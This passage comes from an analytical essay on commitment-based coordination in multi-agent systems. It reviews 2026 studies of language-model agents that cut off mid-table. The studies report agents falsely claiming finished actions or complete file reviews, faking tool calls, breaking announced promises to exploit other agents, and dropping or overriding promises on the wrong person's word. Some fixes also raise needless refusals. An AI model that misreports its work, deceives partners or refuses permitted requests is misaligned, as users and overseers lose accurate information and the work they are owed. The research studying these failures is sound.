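*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) makes such recovery part of how language-model agents work together. An agent that delegates part of its task has to monitor that part and step in when something goes wrong. If the other agent violates its commitment, the delegator closes it and may make a new one with a different agent, while unaffected work continues.

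The mechanism was tested on mathematics, programming and office-type tasks. For the office-type tasks, the tools were divided at random among the agents, so that they had to rely on one another. The mechanism beat strong alternatives by up to 18.7 points in task performance and by 10.2 points on a responsibility score. That score averages four things: how often agents reported a failed tool call, how often they changed course afterwards, how often the change worked, and how much of the task they completed. The fourth is itself task performance, so the two results overlap. Both results are also for the whole mechanism, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from replacing agents that fail.

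### Finding safe commitments

Marengo and colleagues define safety only for single agents and leave teams to later work. Suppose the laboratory and the specialist jointly promise a patient "test · evaluate". The promise seems reasonable because together they perform both events and can agree on the order. But neither controls the whole sequence without a commitment from the other. Marengo and colleagues suggest extending the definitions following van der Hoek and Wooldridge's logic, in which a group can have control that its members lack.

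"Responsibility, control, safety and accountability defined by commitments in multi-agent systems" also considers whether safe commitments could be derived from a specification. The task is to work out what each agent should promise so that a set of rules about order is met, given who performs which event. This is easy for "test · evaluate", where the laboratory commits to the test and the specialist commits to an evaluation if there is a test. It is harder for the rules of a whole hospital, and the paper offers no general method.

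Günay, Winikoff and Yolum come close to this with an algorithm that generates sets of commitments from an agent's goals and capabilities and what it knows about those of other agents. If one set doesn't work out, the agents can switch to another. *Tosca* (2017) instead starts from existing commitments and generates a protocol of messages for carrying them out. It is also meant to preserve "safety", but there the word refers to a property of the protocol, not to whether a debtor has enough control.

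Some of REGULA's designers instead looked for possible violations directly. Marengo's thesis describes a tool that draws a graph of all the states an interaction can reach and marks those that break a rule or leave a commitment unfulfilled. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, in *Engineering Commitment-based Business Protocols with the 2CL Methodology*, make this risk analysis part of a method for businesses whose dealings have to comply with changing regulations. A designer who sees a path to a violation can block the action that leads there or add a warning. For the chair's meeting, such a graph could show that an interruption leads to a violation, but the designer would still have to work out that the member never promised to wait.

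## Promises that language-model agents cannot or do not keep

A debtor that relies on other agents has to assume that they can keep their commitments and that they will. In 2026, researchers tested both assumptions on language-model agents and found neither reliable.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to remind her tomorrow morning to pay the rent, and it says it will. Many chatbots run only when the user writes to them, so no reminder will come. The October 2026 study *Empty Commitments* takes its title from such promises. An agent makes an empty commitment when it promises to act after its current turn but neither its tools nor its runtime give it any way to do so. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back to the user. The runtime is the software that determines when the agent runs and what it remembers.

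A commitment can be empty for three reasons:

- **Capability failure:** no tool performs the action, as when a chatbot without email promises to email a summary.
- **Temporal failure:** the action falls due when the agent is not running, and the agent has no way to schedule it. The rent reminder is an example.
- **Agentive failure:** somebody else has to act, and the agent cannot arrange it. A chatbot might say that a colleague will call back when it has no way to reach any colleague.

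Besides empty commitments, the study counts two other failures. A promise is unanchored if the agent has the right tool but does not call it before the turn ends. In a false action claim, the agent reports the job as done ("Reminder set") instead of promising to do it, although no tool call did it.

### How the study worked

The researchers assembled 293 requests that invite such promises: reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries, and things to remember for the next conversation. They adapted 140 from public collections of voice commands and customer-support messages and wrote the other 153 from templates.

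The researchers sent each request to the models in five setups with different tools. Each setup had two variants. In one, the instructions did not mention what the agent could do after its turn, which the researchers say is how real deployments work. In the other, a short paragraph explained this, for example by stating that the agent runs only when the user sends a message. The models played two personas, a general assistant and a support agent for a fictional utility company. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered every request once in each of the 20 conditions, giving 23,440 responses. The researchers separately ran GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, under the same conditions.

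GPT-6.1 Sol also did much of the labelling. It identified the promises in each response without information about which tools the agent had. For nearly all of these promises, fixed rules then determined whether they were feasible and anchored. The model labelled other features, such as whether a reply claimed that an action had been completed.

Two people checked the automatic labels by labelling 300 responses, 100 of which they both labelled. Their agreement with each other was 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement with the automatic labels was 0.70. The automatic checker caught 92% of the failures they found, but they agreed with only 69% of the failures it reported. Most of its false alarms were replies that declined the request or asked a question.

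### How often the models failed

The open-weight models, acting as general assistants with no tools and nothing stated, failed in 45.9% of responses. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% and claimed to have done something they had not in 8.7%. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3. If we remove the checker's false alarms and ignore the failures it missed, the overall rate is still at least 31.5%.

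| What the agent has | General assistant, nothing stated | General assistant, facts stated | Support agent, nothing stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and document search | 32.8% | 19.5% | 18.3% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% | 14.7% | 16.6% |
| Basic tools and a memory | 28.8% | 22.6% | 16.8% |
| Basic tools and tickets to a human team | 23.7% | 15.4% | 16.7% |

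Each added tool mostly reduces failures on the kind of promise it supports. Across both personas, a scheduler cut failures on reminder requests from 28% to 3%, but the models still failed on 62% of requests to remember something for next time. The support agent failed less often than the general assistant when neither had tools, but it made more promises on other people's behalf. Agentive failures made up 27.3% of its promises, compared with 1.3% of the general assistant's.

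These rates are high partly because every request invites a promise. The researchers also searched 49,368 replies from 2023 and 2024 by chatbots that had no tools. After correcting for false alarms, they estimate about 0.4 empty commitments per 1,000 replies. This rate is low because few users asked for anything to happen later. The researchers expect the problem to grow as people ask assistants to follow up on things.

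GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of responses with no tools and nothing stated, and it made no false action claims in its 5,860 responses. It usually told users it could not do what they asked, or explained how they could do it themselves. The comparison with the other models is not quite fair, because GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own replies and ran with different settings.

With a scheduler available, GPT-6.1 Sol backed 34.8% of its responses with a suitable tool call, compared with 54.8% for the open-weight models. It often asked a question first, such as what time to set the reminder for. The benchmark stops after one turn, so it doesn't test whether the model would have set the reminder once the user answered.

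Unanchored promises were less common than empty ones. Excluding replies that mainly asked for details, the open-weight models with a scheduler failed to make the necessary call for 7.6% of the feasible promises that needed one. The study concludes that such promises remain in every model, but its scheduler figures do not fully support this. Gemma 4 made none as a general assistant, and the estimate for GPT-6.1 Sol was 1.2%, with a margin of error that includes zero.

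### Three fixes and their costs

The simplest fix is to tell the model the facts about its runtime. A stronger fix is a "capability card", which tells the model to call the right tool immediately or admit that it cannot help. The third fix runs the automatic checker on each finished reply and has the model rewrite any reply that fails. The table shows changes, in percentage points, from the general assistant's results when it was told nothing about its runtime. A refusal is needless if the agent could have done what it declined to do.

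| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

An agent without tools cannot needlessly refuse a request, because it cannot do anything the users ask for. Before any fix, models with a scheduler needlessly refused 6.9% of the requests they could serve, and the capability card more than doubled that rate.

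Checking and rewriting replies looks like the best of the three fixes, but the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and then scored the results, so a rewrite that merely got past the checker would count as a success. Checking and rewriting also raised needless refusals by 5 points in the setup with a memory. The rewriting step cannot add a tool call, so it can correct a false promise of a reminder but cannot set the reminder. None of the three fixes reliably makes a model use the tools it has.

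### Empty commitments, control and safety

*Empty Commitments* builds on Singh's account of commitments but does not use REGULA's notions of control and safety. The comparison below therefore does not come from the study, though most of the failures fit those notions fairly well.

| Failure | What is missing in REGULA's terms |
|---|---|
| Capability | Innate control over the promised action |
| Temporal | Control over running again when the action is due |
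| Agentive | Social control over somebody else's action |
| False action claim | The truth of a dialectical commitment |
| Unanchored promise | Nothing, at the time of the promise |

For a temporal failure, the promise is best written as the sequence "run · remind", because the chatbot must be running before it can remind anyone, and it cannot start itself without a scheduler. REGULA's clause for innate control, M10, would not detect this problem if the designer wrote only "remind". M10 requires only one possible future in which the reminder happens, and there is one in which the user happens to write to the chatbot at the right moment the next morning.

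In an agentive failure, a ticket system gives the chatbot the control it lacks. If the support team has committed to calling every customer for whom the chatbot files a ticket, the chatbot has social control over the call, just as the physician controls a test that the laboratory will run on his referral.

An empty commitment is unsafe if its condition already holds, but a conditional one can be both empty and safe. Suppose a chatbot says, "If I notice a mistake later, I'll tell you," but it will not run again unless the user writes. It will not notice anything, so the condition never comes true and the chatbot never violates the commitment. The promise is safe for the chatbot, but the user may stop checking for mistakes herself.

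The comparison fails for unanchored promises. A chatbot with a scheduler says it will send a reminder at 9 am. When it says this, it can still call the scheduler, so it controls the reminder and the promise is safe. It then ends its turn without making the call and loses that control, although no other agent has done anything.

Marengo and colleagues define safety as the debtor's ability to keep its commitment, which doesn't guarantee that it will. The definition still correctly places the fault with the chatbot, since only the chatbot made a mistake. But a user deciding whether to set her own alarm needs to know whether the chatbot has already done its part. Anchoring comes closer to showing this, but the study checks only that the agent called a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would count as anchored.

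### When breaking a promise pays

Other studies examine agents that could have kept their promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models one-off games and told each model which action it had publicly announced. The models took a different action in 56.6% of scenarios. This is weak evidence about promise-keeping, because the models had not chosen the announcements and were instructed to maximise their payout.

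A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), lets agents make their own announcements. Five agents play ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent writes a private plan, announces what it will do, sees all the announcements, and then chooses an action in private. Afterwards it learns what everyone did and rates how much it trusts each of them. The study covers three models and six games, with about 126,000 decisions.

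In one game, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner gains $3, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each gains $2. If one diner orders the expensive dish and the rest order the cheap one, that diner gains $6.80 and the others gain $1.80 each. A diner therefore gains most by persuading the others to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one.

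When all five agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in this game, but only 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Across the six games, the share of broken announcements ranged from 0% to 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick. In the games with the most broken announcements, the agents had already described the deviation in their private plans more than 90% of the time.

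Some of these deviations hurt no one. The Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so they earned nearly the full $3. Claude's behaviour also changed with experience. It broke every announcement in the first round of the dinner game but only 6% in the second.

Mixing models caused more lasting harm. A single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned an average of $0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned $2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the Claude agents announced that they would, but they ordered the expensive one anyway. The gap remained after ten rounds of experience.

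One could argue in defence of Claude and GPT that they were told to maximise their own outcome and that no rule made announcements binding. Whether an announcement creates a commitment depends on what the parties take it to mean. Llama acted as if announcements were binding, and the other models acted as if they were not. A protocol that defined what each message meant would settle which agents had violated a commitment. Shi and colleagues leave open whether explaining these meanings would change how the models play.

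### Unfinished work reported as done

Agents also break commitments when there is no opponent to exploit. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set was small enough for every model to read all of it at once. The researchers compared each agent's final report with a record of the files the agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file.

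Even so, the agents missed at least one file entirely in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The share of incomplete runs with either kind of misleading report ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew to look again.

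Smyth and colleagues also ran 1,200 reviews with six of the models, either requiring them to delegate work to subagents or forbidding it. Delegation increased the number of complete reviews. But when a delegated review was still incomplete, the final report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

The study covers only five kinds of review. Its designers made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates may be lower for everyday tasks. However, nobody told the agents to hide anything or gave them broken tools, and they could have passed the honesty test by admitting they had not finished.

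An agent that agrees to review a set of files but skips some violates a practical commitment. If it then reports that it read them all, it also makes a dialectical commitment to a false claim, which hides the violation. A creditor who tracks commitments through the debtor's reports will record the practical commitment as discharged.

A log that the agent does not write is better evidence of what it did than its own account. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) uses such a log to check what agents say they will do and what they say they have done. Logs in *The Compliance Gap* (2026) showed that six models never followed a procedure by default, even though one of them had agreed to it every time. But agents may be able to tamper with a log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of one hacking incident that found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300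 transcripts.

### Forgetting to act

An agent may also intend to keep a promise but fail to act at the right time. In *PM-Bench*, Liu and Gabriel (2026) gave eight models a simulated week with 81 tasks to do at particular times or after particular events, while they were busy with something else. The score penalised both missed tasks and actions taken at the wrong time. The best of eight agent setups averaged 65.1%. No setup completed more than half of the tasks carried over from an earlier day, or more than half of those whose details had changed.

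Agents acted wrongly far more often when the software prompted them every half hour to consider checking for changes than when they could decide whether to have such prompts. *TriggerBench* (2026) finds that models can recall an intention when asked much more reliably than they act on it unprompted, so memory alone does not explain the failures. The problem may be treatable, since *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (November 2026) reports better results with a memory designed for future intentions.

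### Relying on another agent's word

The experiments show that a debtor learns little just from another agent's promise to help. This does not refute REGULA's definition of safety, which describes what a debtor can guarantee *if* other agents keep their commitments.

The definition of social control already excludes empty commitments, because it requires the agent making the promise to control the promised event. If a laboratory's chatbot promises a physician a test it cannot book, the physician does not have social control over the test. He may wrongly think he does, since he cannot see which tools the chatbot has.

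A single reliability figure, such as the 95% assumed earlier for the laboratory and the specialist, would not help the physician much either. Claude was perfectly honest in one game but broke most of its announcements in another, so its record in the first would not have predicted its behaviour in the second. He needs evidence from dealings where the other agent had similar incentives.

If two laboratories use agents built on the same model, whatever leads one agent to break its promise may also affect the other. This makes replacing a supporter that defaults less reliable, because the replacement may fail for the same reason.

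The physician can reduce his dependence on the agent's word. When a laboratory's agent says it will book a test, he can ask for a confirmation sent directly by the booking system, which would show that the agent had the right tool and used it. Later, he can wait for the test results instead of accepting a message that the test is done. For promises that an agent might profit from breaking, he can prefer a marketplace that penalises violations. These precautions do not settle what happens if the agent drops its promise because somebody asked it to, since that person may not have had the right to release the agent from it.

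## Who may release an agent from a commitment

Alice asks her team's shared assistant to book the meeting room Maple for Friday once the agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Before the agenda is ready, her colleague Bob writes, "Don't book Maple." The assistant has to work out whether Bob can release it from its commitment to Alice.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, hold that he cannot, unless Alice or the company has given him that right. They call the right "standing". A person has standing to release a debtor from a commitment if he or she is:

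- the creditor,
- someone the creditor has named to decide about that commitment, or
- someone whom the governing policy allows to release it.

Bob may therefore have standing to release the assistant from one promise but not another. If he writes that Alice no longer needs the room, he is reporting that Alice has released the assistant, and the assistant should confirm this with her. If he writes that Maple is closed on Friday, he doesn't need standing, because anyone may point out a fact, but the assistant should check that it is true before giving up.

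### Why the creditor decides

Hume and Thomas Scanlon held that promises serve mainly to give people reliable information about what others will do. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, objects that a prediction can also give them this information. Suppose you will enjoy a party only if I stay away, and I tell you that my doctor expects me to be ill in bed. If I turn out to be well, I may owe you a warning, but I can still go. If I had promised to stay away, a warning would not be enough.

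Owens concludes that promises exist because people want authority over what others do. If I promise you a lift home, it is up to you whether I have to drive you. You can therefore release me, since you would hardly have that authority if you had to insist on the lift. On this account, an assistant that lets Bob cancel the booking gives him an authority it has already given to Alice. Scanlon would also side with Alice, since his principle requires the promisor to perform unless the promisee consents to non-performance.

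In *Bipolar Obligation*, Darwall (2013) says that only the promisee, not a third party, can release the promisor, insist on performance, claim an apology or forgive. *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down* points out that anyone may blame a person who breaks a promise without excuse, but only the person owed the act may waive it beforehand.

Whether the creditor can always grant a release is less clear. Owens imagines a smoker who asks the only tobacconist in town to promise never to sell him cigarettes, even if he later begs to be let off. Owens thinks most people would find it hard to say whether the tobacconist wrongs the smoker by giving in. *Promises without release* (Pruss, 2015) considers a boss who promises an employee to fire him if he is late again. The promise would be pointless if the employee could waive it. Neither case is a reason to give outsiders any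 new power to release the debtor.

Singh can accommodate both cases, because in his 1999 theory a creditor may release a debtor only if the applicable "release policy" allows it. The policy comes from the surrounding group, here the company, which can also lend its own power of release to one of its members. Singh analyses such a power as a commitment by the group. Applied to Alice's manager, Carol, it would look like this:

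C(company, Carol, Carol asks for the release, the company releases the assistant)

If the company has made this commitment, Carol has standing to release the assistant from its promise to Alice. Her rank alone does not give her that standing.

### The manager's cancellation

The creditor rule has two simpler alternatives. Under "higher rank wins", the assistant drops the promise if the person cancelling it outranks Alice. Under "last speaker wins", the assistant does whatever the most recent speaker asks.

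| What happens after the promise to Alice | Creditor rule | Higher rank wins | Last speaker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice cancels | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| Bob cancels, and Alice has named him to decide | Drop | Keep | Drop |
| Bob cancels on his own initiative | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Carol cancels, and no policy lets her | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Alice cancels, then Bob says to go ahead after all | Drop | Drop | Keep |

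"Last speaker wins" works well for an assistant with one user, whose latest message normally replaces her earlier ones. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers mostly train models on single-user conversations, and that chat software usually puts several people's messages into a single "user" role. A model might then treat Bob's message much as if Alice had changed her mind.

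Rank helps to settle conflicts between instructions. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a chief executive tells a shared assistant to halt the development of new models, while an engineer tells it to continue and to post updates on a personal blog. The assistant cannot obey both, and the executive is entitled to decide. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to as many as 12 levels of privilege, covering system messages, users, tools and other agents. Without some ranking, text in a tool's output could have as much authority as an instruction from the operator.

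Both papers deal with conflicting instructions, but neither covers what happens to a promise an agent has already made. Carol still has a case for taking Maple after the assistant has promised it to Alice. The room belongs to the company, and Carol may know that the fire inspectors need it on Friday. It would be odd if Alice could stop her manager from taking the room just by asking for it first.

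Carol's rank probably allows her to stop the booking, but not to release the assistant from its promise to Alice. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, treats promises and commands as two ways of creating an obligation. Carol's order may oblige the assistant not to book Maple, while its promise still obliges it to Alice. If the assistant obeys Carol, it should at least tell Alice, who may need another room or want to argue with Carol. If Carol had released the assistant from its promise, it would not owe Alice even a message.

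### An experiment in a team chat

Wei and colleagues tested six models in the chat channels of a fictional company. In each scripted episode, a team member asks for something, such as a room, a software deployment or an order of monitor arms, and the assistant promises it in words the researchers supply. Unrelated messages follow, and then usually a cancellation. After a short or long delay, there is an automatic notice that the condition attached to the promise has been met.

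There are fifteen situations. In one, nobody cancels. In eight, one of four people cancels, either directly or with a hint: the creditor, a colleague she has named, her manager or another colleague. The other six cover second-hand reports from the manager or a colleague, a cancellation by a bot, a colleague who reverses the creditor's cancellation, and true and false claims that the action is impossible. Combining these with eight kinds of promise, three wordings, two delays and two policies gives 1,440 episodes. The researchers used two of the kinds of promise for tuning and took their results from the 1,080 episodes with the other six.

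Under one of the two policies, the assistant is told that only the requester or someone she names may cancel a request, that a manager has no automatic right to do so, and that it should check with the requester if anyone else tries. Its instructions under the other policy don't cover who may cancel. The requester, who is the creditor of the commitment, answers truthfully if the assistant asks her.

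The study separates two errors. An unauthorised release occurs when the assistant drops a promise on the word of someone who has no standing to release it, without asking the creditor. An override occurs when the assistant carries out a promise after someone with that standing has released it. Both measures are needed because an assistant that never drops a promise would make no unauthorised releases, and one that always drops its promises would make no overrides.

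| Model | Dropped when nobody cancelled, no policy | Override: no policy / policy | Unauthorised release: no policy / policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 67% / 62% | 18% / 13% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 53% / 43% | 19% / 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 32% / 25% | 61% / 56% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 21% / 49% | 58% / 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 4% / 8% | 64% / 21% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% / 0% | 28% / 1% |

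The first column of figures shows how often each model dropped a promise that nobody had cancelled, which is the baseline for forgetting. Llama's rate was 64%, so its 61% in the last column is no evidence that it obeys outsiders. GPT-6.1 Sol's 17% comes entirely from one badly written request, which told it to post an announcement but didn't give the text. It sensibly asked for the text, but the script included no answer.

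Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma mostly made the error of overriding. Even after the creditor cancelled the promise directly, Qwen3.5-9B carried it out in 69% of runs. It would reply, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday," and then book the room a few turns later.

Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol had the opposite problem. Without a policy, they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs after a colleague directly cancelled it, mostly without asking anyone. Stating the policy largely eliminated this behavior. It reduced the smaller models' overrides much less, and GPT-6 Luna's became more frequent. Wei and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two Qwen models to size, but the models also differ in version and numerical precision.

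Rank made some difference. Without a policy, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 86% of runs after a manager's hint and in 22% after a colleague's. Across all the models, though, the odds of dropping the promise were nearly six times as high when the person hinting had standing to release the agent from it, and only about 1.6 times as high when that person outranked the creditor.

Wei and colleagues accept that there is no single right answer to whether a model should obey a manager when there is no policy. They leave a manager's direct cancellations and hints out of the error rates unless the policy is stated, and under that policy the manager cannot cancel the commitment. The experiment therefore does not show that models are wrong to obey a manager without a policy, and the claim that the creditor decides "regardless of rank" is an assumption of the study.

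When a colleague reversed the creditor's cancellation and there was no policy, five of the six models wrongly acted on the colleague's "go ahead" in 67% to 100% of runs, often before the original condition had been met. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 8%. The five models seemed to follow whoever spoke last, but models don't always favour the later instruction. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that models followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they arrived in separate messages.

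Commitments explain what is wrong with an unauthorised release better than what is wrong with overriding a release. An assistant that orders 12 monitor arms after the requester has cancelled violates no commitment, because the cancellation ended it. But the assistant no longer has permission to order them. Her request allowed it to spend the company's money, and she withdrew that permission when she cancelled. A colleague who wants the monitor arms can make his own request, and the assistant would then have a commitment to him.

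### Not knowing the rule and losing track

To find the causes of the two errors, Wei and colleagues gave the assistant in the setting without a policy correct information that a real assistant would have to work out for itself. They call these interventions oracles. The first adds two sentences stating that a promise belongs to the person who received it and that only she, or someone she names, can release the assistant from it. The second shows the assistant, after every message, what it has promised and to whom. The third also shows whether anyone entitled to release the assistant from the promise has done so.

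| Information supplied | Override, Gemma | Override, GPT-6 Luna | Unauthorised release, Qwen3.8-27B | Unauthorised release, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 21% | 64% | 28% |
| The rule | 46% | 33% | 37% | 7% |
| The promise and its creditor | 74% | 37% | 10% | 0% |
| The promise, its creditor and whether it still stands | 32% | 3% | 10% | 0% |

The larger models kept track of the conversation but lacked the rule, so giving them either the rule or the creditor's name made them more careful. The smaller models lost track of the cancellation. Giving them the creditor's name did not help, and it made Gemma, Llama and GPT-6 Luna worse, probably because the display still listed an open commitment to Alice after she had cancelled it. Only showing the commitment's current status substantially reduced the smaller models' overrides, and it did not help Llama.

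Letting the smaller models reason before answering had a similar effect to using a larger model. Gemma's overrides fell from 53% to 9% without a policy, but its unauthorised releases, after subtracting the baseline for forgetting, rose from 11% to 46%.

### A ledger of promises

A working assistant has no oracle, so the researchers gave five of the models a ledger for recording each promise, its creditor and any change of status. The software showed the ledger to the assistant after every message. The researchers left out GPT-6.1 Sol because it had no overrides to fix.

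Without a policy, the ledger nearly eliminated overrides in four of the five models. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 67% to 6%, while that of Llama, the exception, fell only from 32% to 24%. But the models also recorded releases by people who had no authority to grant them, in 42% to 85% of the runs where such a person spoke. They then acted on those entries, and Gemma's unauthorised releases, again net of forgetting, rose from 11% to 55%.

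The ledger worked best together with the stated policy. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of episodes correctly with both, 49% with the policy alone and 43% with the ledger alone. The other four models improved on the policy alone by 4 to 10 points, which is within the margin of error. Wei and colleagues say that the combination matches or beats the best oracle, but the comparison favours the ledger because the oracle runs did not include the policy.

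In these short, scripted conversations, only the creditor answers questions. In a real office, the assistant could also ask Bob why he wants to cancel, and Alice might take a day to reply.

### An outsider's word in a chain of promises

Wei and colleagues test one promise at a time. Marengo and colleagues define control and safety but do not consider a debtor that wrongly thinks it is free of its commitment. The following argument combines their work but appears in neither paper.

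Take the laboratory's unconditional commitment to the physician:

C(laboratory, physician, ⊤, test)

1. This commitment gives the physician social control over the test and helps to make his own promise to the patient safe.
2. A clerk at the specialist's clinic tells the laboratory's agent not to bother with the test. The clerk is not the creditor, and neither the physician nor any policy has given him standing to release the laboratory. The commitment therefore remains in force.
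3. The laboratory's agent drops the test anyway.
4. By the definitions, the physician still has social control and his promise is still safe, but nobody is going to run the test.

Safety assumes that other agents keep their commitments, and the laboratory is about to violate one. The physician may not find out until the test is overdue, when it could be too late to find another laboratory. He would know about a genuine release because he would have granted it himself. But unlike Alice, who could have read Bob's message in the team's channel, he cannot see what people write to the laboratory.

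The mistake can also affect other commitments. If the laboratory tells the specialist that the test is cancelled, and her commitment is conditional on the test, she can give the appointment to someone else without violating her commitment. The physician then loses both the test and the appointment, although only the laboratory has done anything wrong.

Even the patient cannot release the laboratory from its commitment to do the test, because the laboratory made that commitment to the physician. She can release the physician, who made his commitment to her. She can also refuse to give blood, in which case the laboratory should tell the physician that it cannot do the test.

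The physician can reduce the risk by asking the laboratory for a second commitment:

C(laboratory, physician, someone else tries to cancel the test, the laboratory checks with the physician before dropping it)

This commitment is safe for the laboratory, which can always send a message before it acts, but its agent may not keep it. The policy in the experiment called for the same kind of check, and after messages from people without standing to release the promise, GPT-6.1 Sol consulted the creditor in 98% of runs, Qwen3.8-27B in 46% and Qwen3.5-9B in 13%. Unless the physician knows that the laboratory's agent reliably makes this check, he should also confirm with the booking system, well before the test is due, that the appointment still exists.

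## Accountability as the right to demand an explanation

If the laboratory drops the patient's test, it owes the physician an explanation because it committed to him that it would do the test. It owes no explanation to the clerk who told it to skip the test. Before the test was due, the physician had the standing to release the laboratory from its commitment. Afterwards, he needs the standing to call it to account, and Chopra and Singh treat that standing as the core of accountability.

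### Where the standing comes from

Chopra and Singh, in *The Thing Itself Speaks* (2014), describe accountability as a relation between an account-giver, which must explain its conduct, and an account-taker, which has the right to demand the explanation. That right rests on an expectation about how the account-giver will behave. The expectation must be legitimate, because people expect many things of each other that they have no right to.

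In one of their examples, a group has a habit that the last person out of a meeting room turns off the lights. While this is only a habit, nobody who forgets has to explain why. Once the group declares it a rule, whoever leaves last is accountable for the lights. An organisation that recognises such rules may also hear complaints about them, and can then expel a member or take the complaint to a larger body.

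Chopra and Singh call an expectation with this backing an accountability requirement. A commitment is one kind, in which the debtor is the account-giver and the creditor is the account-taker. If Alice has paid for her novel and has not received it by the end of the month, she can ask EBook why. EBook has to answer even if it has an excellent excuse, because she cannot learn of the excuse otherwise.

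### Free to break the rule, obliged to explain

Chopra and Singh (2021) write that accountability "makes autonomy acceptable". Independent agents can break any rule, which would be intolerable if nobody could ask them why. Preventing every violation would take away their autonomy. Accountability lets an agent violate an expectation but requires it to explain itself.

For example, suppose a physician misses a routine appointment because the hospital has called him to an urgent consultation. If the patient only counts the commitments he has violated, she may wrongly think him unreliable. Once she hears the reason, she may trust him more than before.

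Some violations also show that a rule needs changing. *From Social Machines to Social Protocols* (Chopra and Singh, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a physician who exempts a child from vaccination because of a medical risk that is missing from the official list. The exemption breaks the rule but may save the child's life, and the authorities may later add the risk to the list.

Some computer scientists instead define accountability as the penalty an agent bears for breaking a rule. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, object with the case of Don, a nurse who will lose his bonus if he gives a certain drug without a physician's prescription. If accountability were only the penalty, the rule would become "do not give the drug, or else pay", and a nurse who paid would owe no explanation. Don would also still be accountable if he gave the drug without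 a prescription to a patient whose heart had stopped, knowing that nobody would punish him, and he might even earn praise.

The objection about paying applies only to a penalty that works like a price. It does not rule out a right to punish Don after hearing what he has to say. Chopra and Singh allow for such a right but treat it as a separate step.

### Tracing an act and depending on one

Other systems that claim to provide accountability keep a record of who did what. Chopra and Singh call this traceability and argue that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. If a patient's records leak, she can hold the hospital to account even if the thief is untraceable or faulty equipment caused the leak. If Alice gets Bob to open a file for her, a perfect access log will identify Bob, but Alice is still accountable for the rule she broke.

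Both points seem right, but accountability needs some evidence. The patient has to learn of the leak before she can ask about it, and the hospital can hardly explain it without records. Chopra and Singh accept part of this in 2014, when they say accountability is meaningless if the account-taker cannot observe the thing in question. So the account-taker must be able to see whether the debtor met the expectation, though not necessarily who caused the failure. When a language-model agent skips files and then reports a complete review, its users cannot see that it failed, so they have no reason to call it to account even though they have the standing to do so.

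Chopra and Singh also distinguish accountability from dependency. Some software design methods, such as i* and Tropos, start from a diagram of who relies on whom. The organiser of a meeting relies on an invitee to attend, but that alone does not make the invitee accountable for attending. She becomes accountable by accepting the invitation, even if she never meant to come. The dependency would be the same if the organiser were instead accountable to an important guest for getting the invitee there. The patient likewise depends on the laboratory, which has made no commitment to her.

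A dependency diagram may also show the organiser relying on the scheduling software. In Chopra and Singh's view, only people and organisations can be accountable, so the organiser needs a commitment from whoever operates the software.

### Authorisations, prohibitions and powers

Chopra and Singh add three other norms to commitments as sources of accountability. The party that must answer is not always the one whose action is at issue.

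| Norm | What it means | Account-giver | Account-taker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The debtor will bring something about, or vouches that it is true | The debtor | The creditor |
| Authorisation | One party allows another to do something | The party that gave permission | The party that received it |
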